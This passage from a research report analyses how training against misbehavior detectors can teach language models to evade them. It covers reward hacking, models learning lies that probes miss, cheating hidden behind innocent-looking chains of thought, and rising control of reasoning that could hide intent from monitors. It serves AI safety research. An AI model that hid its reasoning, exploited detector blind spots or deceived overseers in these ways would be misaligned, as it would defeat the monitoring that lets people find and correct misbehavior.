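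For misbehavior detectors, the more serious risk may come from the task reward. Bounding a detector's score protects it from heavy tails but also limits how much it can subtract from the reward. Suppose a trading agent's reward is its profit, which Kwa and colleagues use as an example of a heavy-tailed reward that developers can't safely cap. If the penalty for a flagged trade is at most 10 points and a fraudulent trade occasionally earns 10,000, fraud is profitable even if the detector catches it every time. Strong optimization would then produce more misbehavior but no evasion, since the agent would have no need to avoid the detector.

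The evidence so far gives little reason to think heavy tails caused the 2022 declines. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, although they note that OpenAI's might have been different.

### An accidental test at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally exposed some of its models' reasoning to graders during reinforcement learning. A grader is a language model that scores a transcript, and the score affects the reward. OpenAI had found earlier that penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its misbehavior, so the mistake could have made models already in use harder to monitor.

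Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's disclosure, which the AI safety group had seen in draft. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. OpenAI noticed the problem after it built a system to detect chain-of-thought grading and scanned its past training runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

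OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They disagreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different prompts.
- It measured monitorability over the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant.
- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on monitorability. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
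- It ran separate experiments that put deliberate pressure on features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change them, though all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the grading probably had little effect. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the mistake. Still, all these tests could miss a small effect. Graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the pressure would still have applied to 1.5 billion tokens.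 That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines.

Redwood's main example is a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of graded episodes and loses reward only in those. With 1.5% of episodes graded, that is 15 in every million, or about 150 in a run of ten million, which might be enough to teach the model never to mention the subject. Its monitorability score could stay the same because the score measures other things. Checking for this directly would require reading transcripts from both before and after the grading, and at a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one mention.

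Redwood put the chance that the grading suppressed something like this at about 3%. It also thought such a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. But developers would lose the early evidence that the model has bad goals.

The accident is therefore evidence against the view that any pressure on the reasoning quickly ruins it. It is weaker evidence about strong optimization because, although the run was very large, the reward hardly depended on the reasoning.

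Redwood also thought other influences might matter more than the accident, including training on the outputs of earlier models and pressure that spreads from outputs to reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies a second way this pressure can spread, besides the shared habits described earlier. A model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so innocent-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely. If it does, rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. Neither route requires a grader that reads the reasoning, so a developer could eliminate accidental grading and still lose the ability to monitor the reasoning.

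### Rewards that conflict

The amount of training may matter less than what it rewards. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict, before training begins, whether it will harm monitorability. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites it as a possible argument for training against some reasoning monitors. Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into two terms, one that depends only on the final output and one that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The first puts pressure on the work the model does to reach its answer, and the second on the words it writes along the way.

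| Relation between the two terms | What it means | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the work that earns the output reward | It falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text both scores well and describes the work accurately | It stays the same |
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well also leads to better outputs | It improves |

A penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with a coding test that a model can pass only by cheating. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal to that test, because a model can plan a cheat as clearly in capitals as in lower case. A reward for sound intermediate steps in a proof is aligned with a reward for a correct proof.

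Kaufmann and colleagues tested the scheme on two tasks: inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they did not. In the coin task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. That penalty was unrelated to misbehavior, so conflicting rewards can make reasoning unreadable even when nobody is monitoring for misbehavior.

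Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize. The models seemed to have a strong tendency to write down what they were doing, and only strong pressure overcame it. Some earlier experiments that put pressure on the reasoning may have seen no evasion because training stopped too soon.

The scheme fits the earlier arithmetic of adversarial selection well. If a model can earn the output reward honestly and write reasoning that scores well, it gains nothing by hiding, so Δ is zero and extra training doesn't favor the blind spot. If the model can earn the output reward only by cheating and avoid the penalty only by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, silent cheating earns the most, and extra training keeps making it more common.

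In practice, the hard part is classifying the rewards correctly. A developer who believes only honest code can pass the tests will think a penalty for planning to cheat is aligned with the tests. If the tests have a flaw that nobody has noticed, the same penalty is in conflict with them. Most developers who use a detector do so because they can't rule out such flaws.

### Losses without any reward on the reasoning

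Some losses in monitorability grow with training even when the reward includes no check for misbehavior. For *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers at Qualcomm and two universities trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, rewarding shorter reasoning only if the answer was correct. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how complete and easy to follow it was.

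| Test | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (math) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

On all three tests, the second hundred steps did nearly four-fifths as much damage as the first. This is fairly clear evidence that damage can grow with optimization strength without any selection against a detector. The damage was small, though, and the rating doesn't measure how much misbehavior a monitor would have missed.

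*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports much larger failures. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One reward favored answers longer than a stated word limit, another favored Google's responses over Anthropic's in comparisons that people had judged equal, and the third favored code that passed some tests but failed others. By the end of training, the models followed the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. The monitor flagged about 18% of this hacking, which implies that roughly seven in ten outputs were undetected hacks.

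These runs neither rewarded nor penalized the reasoning, so the two kinds of reward could not have conflicted. On the length task, models reasoned about keeping within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length. When Yan and Hewitt removed the limit from the prompt, average monitorability stayed about as low, so the contradiction between the instructions and the reward wasn't the cause either.

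This limits the scheme of Kaufmann and colleagues but doesn't refute it. They mainly had in mind tasks in which the model has to do important work in its chain of thought, whereas a model can write too much without any planning. On tasks that require little reasoning, a developer can avoid every conflict and still end up with a great deal of misbehavior that the monitor misses.

These runs also show that the miss rate can be misleading. Monitorability stayed low as training made hacking more common, so the amount of undetected misbehavior grew with optimization strength. That growth didn't require the detector to get any worse.

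### Amount and conflict together

When a monitor's verdict is part of the reward and cheating increases that reward, even a modest training run can produce severe evasion. The same Qualcomm study used a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 that had learned to pass visible coding tests while avoiding flags from a chain-of-thought monitor. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor flagged only 1.4% of the cheating, so about 85% of the model's solutions were undetected cheats. The monitor flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, so it was no longer useful for telling the two apart. The researchers picked this checkpoint because it concealed its failures so often, so the figures show how severe evasion can be rather than a typical level.

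OpenAI's accident involved far larger models and probably far more training, with no clear loss. The amount of training alone can't easily explain this difference, but it makes sense if the effect depends on the amount of training multiplied by how strongly the reward depends on hiding something. Redwood Research's review makes a similar assumption. If seeing the reasoning changes a grader's scores by only a ten-thousandth as much as they normally vary, then 100 million graded episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. Redwood admits that there is no strong evidence for this proportionality. If it is even roughly right, a weak conflict is safe in a small experiment but not necessarily in a large production run.

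More pressure from the detector can also reduce evasion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the research group FAR AI in which coding models learned to cheat on tests while deception probes affected their reward. Some models evaded the probes, but the models became honest when the detector penalty and the KL penalty were both large enough.

A simple calculation shows how a larger detector penalty could do this. Suppose cheating earns 1 point more than honest work, and even the best-hidden cheating raises the detector's score by 0.05. With the reward equal to the task reward minus λ times the detector's score, the advantage of hidden cheating is

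Δ = 1 − 0.05 × λ

At λ = 10, hidden cheating still earns half a point more than honest work, so more training will make it more common. The two earn the same at λ = 20, and honest work earns more above that. But if the detector has a blind spot where cheating doesn't raise its score at all, Δ stays at 1 for every λ, and a larger penalty eliminates only the cheating that the detector detects.

A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent evasion either. It makes a model slower to exploit a blind spot, but in the UK AI Security Institute experiment described earlier, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, it also led the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while cheating in its code.

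The evidence therefore suggests that whether training selects for evasion depends more on conflict than on the amount of pressure, while the amount affects how far the evasion spreads. We don't know how far it would eventually spread. In the Gemini 4 Argon test run described earlier, about a third of reward hacks were silent by the end, but with figures for only the start and the end, we can't tell whether that share was leveling off or would have kept rising in a longer run. An experiment could settle this by holding the rewards fixed, varying both the length of training and the share of episodes the monitor grades, and counting all misbehavior with a method never used in training.

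## Whether a better detector yields honesty or hidden misbehavior

A developer who finds that a model evades a detector will usually want a better detector. Even a mediocre detector can make honesty earn more reward than lying if its misses are random, but a model that can learn where the misses are may still find some to exploit in an excellent one. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment tests this most directly, because they trained many models against the same kind of probe and varied how many lies it caught.

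### How the lie-detector experiment worked

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Each question also comes with a set of facts, at least one of them awkward. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts provided, which leaves little room to dispute which answers are lies.

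They set aside a tenth of the data to fit the probe and to test the finished models. On the other 58,500 pairs, simulated labelers chose between the two answers with help from the probe. The payoffs, as described earlier, were 2 for a lie the probe missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. A standard formula turns these payoffs into preferences:

probability of choosing the lie = e^(payoff of lie) / (e^(payoff of lie) + e^(payoff of truth))

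Labelers therefore preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the lie went undetected and 12% of the time when it was caught (the paper gives 5%, which doesn't match its formula). The probe had no other role in training. It was applied to the original model's activity, so only a change in the text could lower the probe's score.

The researchers compared two training methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it writes itself. A reward model first learns to predict the labelers' preferences. The model in training then writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is off-policy, meaning that the model learns only from existing pairs of answers. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less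 likely.

With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on how many lies the probe caught. Above about 90%, the models ended up mostly honest. Below about 70 to 75%, they lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the probe used in training caught hardly any of those lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the probe got worse, and it stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The paper examines three of the finished models more closely:

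| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labeling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, so training with the probe left it more honest in the better runs. Some of that improvement may have come from an initial round in which the model imitated the preferred answers.

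The KL penalty mattered most when the probe was mediocre. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, a penalty weight below 0.05 led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while larger weights reduced lying toward zero. With a probe that caught 91%, the weight made much less difference, and with DPO Cundy and Gleave measured no difference. At the weakest weight, 0.001, every answer followed the same template with a few phrases changed to fit the question, as would be expected if the model had concentrated its behavior in one blind spot.

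Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became honest when the probe caught more than 90% of lies, but the results varied too much to show a trend with model size.

### Why the threshold points to a search

These results are hard to explain by random error. If the probe caught a share t of lies purely at random, the average lie would earn

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This falls below the payoff for the truth once t exceeds one third. With a reward model that was fitted to the labelers' preferences but could not distinguish the lies that escape detection, the break-even point would be slightly higher, at 38%. Any probe that caught more than 38% of lies should therefore have made models honest, but they lied in most of their answers even with probes that caught nearly 70%. In the run where the probe caught 57% of lies, an ordinary lie would have earned an average of 0.29, far less than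 the truth. The model must have learned to tell lies that escaped much more often than ordinary ones, which is adversarial selection as this report defines it.

The honest results also need explaining, because the incentive to lie remained. At the default penalty weight of 0.1, the selection model described earlier predicts that undetected lies would grow from 0.1% of answers to 96%. Yet with a probe that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers. It ended up mostly honest because training did not find the probe's remaining blind spots, although exploiting them would have increased its reward.

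The reward model may limit evasion because it has to learn from the preferences which lies the probe misses, and a better probe leaves fewer examples. The 58,500 pairs include about 17,500 undetected lies if the probe catches 70%, and about 2,900 if it catches 95%. If the reward model can recognize only broad groups of similar lies, it will rate a group above the truth only when at least 62% of the lies in it escape detection. Fewer groups meet that condition as the probe improves.

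Cundy and Gleave tested this idea by training the reward model on the exact payoffs, as a stand-in for a more powerful one. The detection rate needed for honesty rose from about 60% to about 75%. When the probe caught 88% of lies, the improved reward model recognized 35% of the lies it missed. When the probe caught 70%, that share was 55%, and lying had risen from about 25% of answers to about 90%. The researchers doubt that the change in recognition explains the whole increase in lying. Still, selection can turn a small advantage into a large change in behavior, so lying need not rise in proportion to recognition.

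If this account is right, the threshold depends on the whole training setup, not just the probe. A developer with a stronger reward model, more data or a weaker KL penalty would need a better probe to get an honest model. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a detector must be in other setups.

The difference between GRPO and DPO is also consistent with a search for undetected lies. Under GRPO, the model writes eight answers and learns which ones score best, so it can discover lies that escape the detector. Under DPO, it only sees finished pairs and mostly picks up the labelers' average preference. With a probe that catches 82% of lies, labelers would choose the lie in about 23% of pairs, or 17% by the paper's own figures. The DPO model lied in 15% of its answers, which looks more like ordinary proxy error, where wrong labels produce a roughly proportional amount of wrong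 behavior. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the two methods differ in other ways. For example, DPO has no separate reward model, and this version included extra terms that keep the preferred answers likely.

### What the setup builds in

The experiment assumes that labelers who miss a lie prefer it to the truth on every kind of question, so the results show how training affects models when lying is rewarded, but not how often real training rewards it. The dataset doesn't measure any quality besides honesty, so a model can't get a higher reward by giving a better honest answer. The experiment also used only one dataset and started from models that their developers had already trained to be honest.

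A "better" detector here is mostly the same probe set to flag more answers. At one setting, it caught about 68% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers. At a stricter setting, it caught 91% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers. In the main design, these false alarms raised labeling costs but didn't teach the model anything wrong, because an expensive labeler checked every flagged answer and cleared the truthful ones.

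Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant in which a flagged answer got the low payoff without review. The results were similar until the probe caught about 90% of lies. Above that, lying became more common again, probably because the penalty now also fell on many truthful answers. These runs were preliminary, and much of the increase came from a single model. But they suggest that a developer who relies on the detector alone can't make training safer just by lowering the threshold for flagging an answer.

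The evasive models had not learned to look honest either. In the run with 93% lies, nearly all the answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Training had favored lies that scored just low enough to avoid a flag, and scoring any lower earned no extra reward.

### Detector quality in the scaling laws

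Research on reward models suggests that improving a detector can have gradual effects. When Gao and colleagues used larger proxy reward models, both coefficients in their formula for best-of-n selection changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the model's size. In reinforcement learning, the initial rate of improvement, α, hardly changed with size, but β, which governs the later decline, got smaller.

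Under the formula for reinforcement learning in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the true score rises by at most β × e^(α/β − 1), where α and β are fitted coefficients. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, this maximum gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the KL divergence at which it occurs rises from about 7 nats to 20. A modestly better proxy, with a lower β, can therefore allow much more optimization before the true score declines.

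More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance, and this minimum was about the same for larger proxies. Four times as much fresh data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference.

These experiments don't say how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad and colleagues address that in their 2026 paper with a simplified model in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget in nats, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

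gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The formula combines two limits. First, a model that can move only K nats from its starting point can improve by at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so a developer can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so the second limit is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

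The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of optimization. If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They chose the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true score that each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a curve proportional to the square root of M explained only 80%. The pattern still held after they added noise that changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

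This is essentially a law of ordinary Goodhart drift. In the simplified model, the proxy errs because it was trained on too little data, and its errors shrink as the data grows. The simplified model leaves out blind spots that more labels would not fix. If labelers overlook the same kind of lie every time, another 300,000 comparisons will repeat the mistake. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, so they could not show what happens when training moves a model step by step toward new kinds of answers.

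### Whether test accuracy predicts robustness

Developers usually judge a detector by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. That works well for selection that stays close to the starting model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that its scores strongly predict results in best-of-n selection, but that RLHF results also depend on whether the reward model and the model being trained come from the same family. A likely reason for caution, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during training the reward model scores only what the current model writes, which may be very different from the benchmark's examples. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal error on held-out data are equally robust, but they tested this only when selecting the best of 1,000 answers.

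The most informative test compares detectors that are about equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. They penalized cheating flagged by a monitor, which was a probe, a language-model judge, or a simulated monitor that randomly flipped some of the true labels. The simulated monitors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the ordinary probe and judge, most runs still ended in cheating.

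The payoffs roughly explain the outcome for the simulated monitors. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and a flag subtracts 3, so a cheat earns 0.8 on average when the monitor is 90% accurate. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, assuming it succeeds 35% of the time and the monitor wrongly flags it 10% of the time. By the same arithmetic, honest attempts earn more than cheats once such a monitor is right about 83% of the time. The real monitors failed because the model found cheats that they flagged less often than the average cheat. This agrees with the lie-detector results and is better evidence in one respect, because here the researchers made the errors random instead of only calculating what random errors would do.

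The probe in this experiment read the activity of the model being trained, which the frozen probe in the lie-detector experiment could not do. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first exploited mistakes that the probe had made from the start. The model's activity changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores only after cheating had become common.

Accuracy on old data was also a poor predictor of how well a judge would work during training. Wong and colleagues tried four language models as judges, all with about the same accuracy on a fixed test. After training against the more capable GLM 5.1, the model solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. In a separate task of writing biographies without inventing facts, a probe detected 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during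 reinforcement learning. Better detectors still helped. A more capable judge with a lower flagging threshold, combined with easier problems, almost eliminated the fabrications.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies of verifiers, the automatic checkers that decide whether an answer earns a reward. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer makes the same kind of error as a detector that misses a lie. They find that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that test accuracy predicts the outcome only coarsely. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But elsewhere, a much more accurate verifier added only 0.8 points when used as a reward, and a less accurate checklist judge trained better models than specialized reward models did.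 Nearly all the studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, so the pattern may not be general.

When the errors are random, simple accuracy figures are enough for many purposes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a checker by

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

where a true positive is a correct answer that the checker accepts. In that model, learning slows in proportion to J but still goes in the right direction as long as J is above zero. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the test results for whole groups of answers at random. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the final score stayed within one percentage point of training without noise, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. They point out that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

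A patterned error can do far more damage at a low rate. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained a certain word, and accuracy after training fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that when the same flaw worked 80% of the time, training slowed down a lot but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the flaw. A likely reason is that a trick that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, well below what a model can earn by answering correctly 85.6% of the time. So a detector can remove the incentive to exploit a blind spot even if it still misses half of those cases.

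Blind spots also matter less if the starting model almost never reaches them. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple kind of model that errors on sufficiently rare outputs hardly affect training, even when the calculation covers every possible output. But in their bound, the permitted starting probability of these outputs shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. They used such results to design measures that weigh errors by how much harm they do. These measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

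### Several detectors or one better one

If the danger lies in patterned misses, adding a detector with different blind spots could do more good than improving the one a developer already has. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of misbehavior, and the developer penalizes anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, only 1% gets past both. In general, for two detectors with the same miss rate m and a correlation φ between their misses,

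share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Real detectors appear to be far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges. By the usual formula, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. At the same correlation, the two detectors in the example would both miss 4.5% of misbehavior, so the pair would be only slightly better than a single detector that misses 5%.

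Choosing better judges can make this problem worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the strongest judges are more accurate on a standard benchmark but share more of their remaining errors. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since the correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. Mixing strong judges with weaker open-weight ones gave more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the mixture wasn't always more accurate, presumably because the weaker judges make more mistakes.

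Experiments show that combining reward models helps in training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared ways of combining their scores, including cautious rules that give a low score when the models disagree. Under the cautious rules, the true score did not decline with best-of-n selection, but it still declined with reinforcement learning unless training included a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared groups of reward models pretrained separately with groups that shared pretraining and differed only in later training. The separately pretrained groups worked better but did not eliminate reward hacking. Both results make sense if combining reward models protects only against errors they don't share.

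In the coding experiment, training against one judge also made others less accurate. In the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while three judges that played no part in training lost between 30% and 34%. About three-quarters of the loss therefore carried over to the other judges, so a panel of all four would probably have added little protection. The more capable judge did better when the researchers trained against it from the start, which is some evidence for improving one detector rather than adding several similar ones. But none of these researchers compared the two approaches directly, and Gupta and Joshi note that the methods for combining judges in their survey have not been tested in reinforcement learning.

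Detectors that read different things, such as a probe that reads internal activity and a judge that reads text, might make fewer of the same mistakes than two judges would. A developer could measure this overlap before training, but the measurement would have the same weakness as test accuracy. If two detectors miss the same 4.5% of ordinary misbehavior, a random search takes only about twice as long to find a shared blind spot as it takes to find a blind spot in one detector that misses 10%. Once training finds the shared blind spot, nearly all the remaining misbehavior could fall within it.

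## Whether evasion grows with the model's capability

The lie-detector experiment showed no clear trend with model size, but all its models were small by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model could evade detectors more often because it produces more kinds of misbehavior that a detector misses, because training finds that misbehavior faster, or because the model can predict what the detector will flag.

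### Repertoire, search and prediction

A model that can cheat in a hundred ways gives a detector more unfamiliar cases than a model that can cheat in three. If ordinary drift is the cause of evasion, the detector should both miss more cheating and flag more honest work as the model becomes more capable, because a stronger model's honest work is also less familiar. If adversarial selection is the cause, the misses should be concentrated where undetected cheating earns more reward than honest work.

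But capability also changes how often cheating increases the reward. Suppose a coding model can solve 20% of its problems honestly, and it gets one point for passing the tests whether or not it cheats. The advantage of unseen cheating, Δ, is 0 on the problems it can solve and 1 on the rest. If β is 0.1 and unseen cheating starts at 0.1% of samples, then at the KL-penalized optimum described earlier, the model cheats unseen in 96% of its answers to the problems it can't solve, which is 77% of all its answers.

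Now suppose a stronger model solves 90% of the problems honestly but starts with ten times as much unseen cheating. Unseen cheating falls to about 11% of all answers. If the developer then switches to harder problems, so that the model again solves only 20%, that share rises to 80%. The model's capability relative to its tasks therefore matters more than its overall capability, and developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks.

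Faster search produces the same result sooner. In the earlier example, the odds of unseen misbehavior doubled with each round of training and passed 1 to 1 after ten rounds. If a stronger model learned fast enough to quadruple the odds each round, it would take five rounds. Drift would speed up too, so the drift explanation predicts no difference between a strong and a weak model after the same amount of optimization.

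A model can predict which of its lies a detector will miss only if the misses follow a pattern. If they are random, even a perfect understanding of the detector gives the model no advantage under drift. A model that finds a pattern can immediately use it to evade the detector deliberately, without any reward for doing so.

### Two sizes of policy in 2022

Gao and colleagues optimized two GPT-3 models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same small proxy reward model. The true scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers called this "contrary to intuition" because one might expect the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The gap between proxy score and true score was also almost the same, though the larger policy gained less from optimization. They saw similar results with a much larger proxy.

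Ordinary drift easily explains this. In best-of-n selection, how much the score overstates the winner's quality depends mainly on the number of samples and the size of the proxy's errors. In the earlier noise model, the best of 100 answers gained 1.77 in true quality, and its score overstated that quality by the same amount. Suppose a larger model's answers are more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in quality instead of 1. The gain then falls by 15%, to 1.51, while the overstatement grows by only 5%, to 1.86. The 2022 experiment likewise found a smaller benefit with nearly the same gap between score and quality.

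The result is weaker evidence against adversarial selection. In reinforcement learning, a comparison at equal KL divergence hides any difference in learning speed, because a policy that learns faster reaches the same divergence in fewer steps. A fivefold difference in size is also modest. The proxy scored general quality, so the experiment didn't test whether the larger model had more ways to misbehave undetected.

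Comparing the two models provides almost no evidence about deliberate evasion, since Gao and colleagues thought both were too weak to do it. If so, the comparison can't show what happens once a model is able to.

### Work that leaves no written trace

For chain-of-thought monitoring, the most important capability growth is in what a model can do without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with competition math problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong student would need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, includes AISI's estimates of the difficulty at which a model solves half the problems without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in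 its training data. By December, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about 6.

OpenAI compared how well monitors worked on Astra and Sol when nobody had asked either model to hide anything. The results depended on what the monitor could read:

| What the monitor reads | Monitorability of Astra compared with Sol |
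|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the loss to chains of thought that are shorter and contain less information. On two tests, though, the loss remained even when the reasoning was equally long. The improvement for monitors that read only actions is partly real, because on some tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another case the improvement came from the monitor's false alarms about Sol.

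This looks more like drift than selection. Changing models made one kind of monitor worse and another better, and some of the difference came from false alarms. But some part of Astra's training may have rewarded saying less.

### Control of the chain of thought

A model can deliberately keep something out of its reasoning only if it can control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. DeepSeek R1 scored lowest, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Models often recognized in their reasoning that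 they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

That study found a mixed relationship between capability and control. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, although the effect tapered off at larger sizes. But control fell when models reasoned for longer, and one small model lost more than nine-tenths of its control during reinforcement learning on math. Telling models they were being monitored raised their control scores only slightly.

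Six months later, the picture had changed. OpenAI reports control by length, since long reasoning is harder to control. These figures are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Instructions followed | Odds of following |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 1 to 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.6 to 1 |

The odds rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. Measured in odds, the second increase was no larger than the first, though three models are too few to establish a trend. In AISI's own test, Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

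Control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought caused this, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain it. OpenAI found that control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning, which would make sense if both come from general capability, but it is still investigating the cause.

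How much this matters for detectors is less certain. OpenAI calls the instructions practical proxies. It wrote that an ideal test would use models that pursue misaligned goals on their own and check whether they can control their reasoning to evade a monitor. It also warned that the existing test could overestimate or underestimate control, because it covers only a few kinds of control. Wang and colleagues likewise describe control as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. In the separate OpenAI tests mentioned earlier, more controllable models were no better at getting past monitors.

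### Evasion on request

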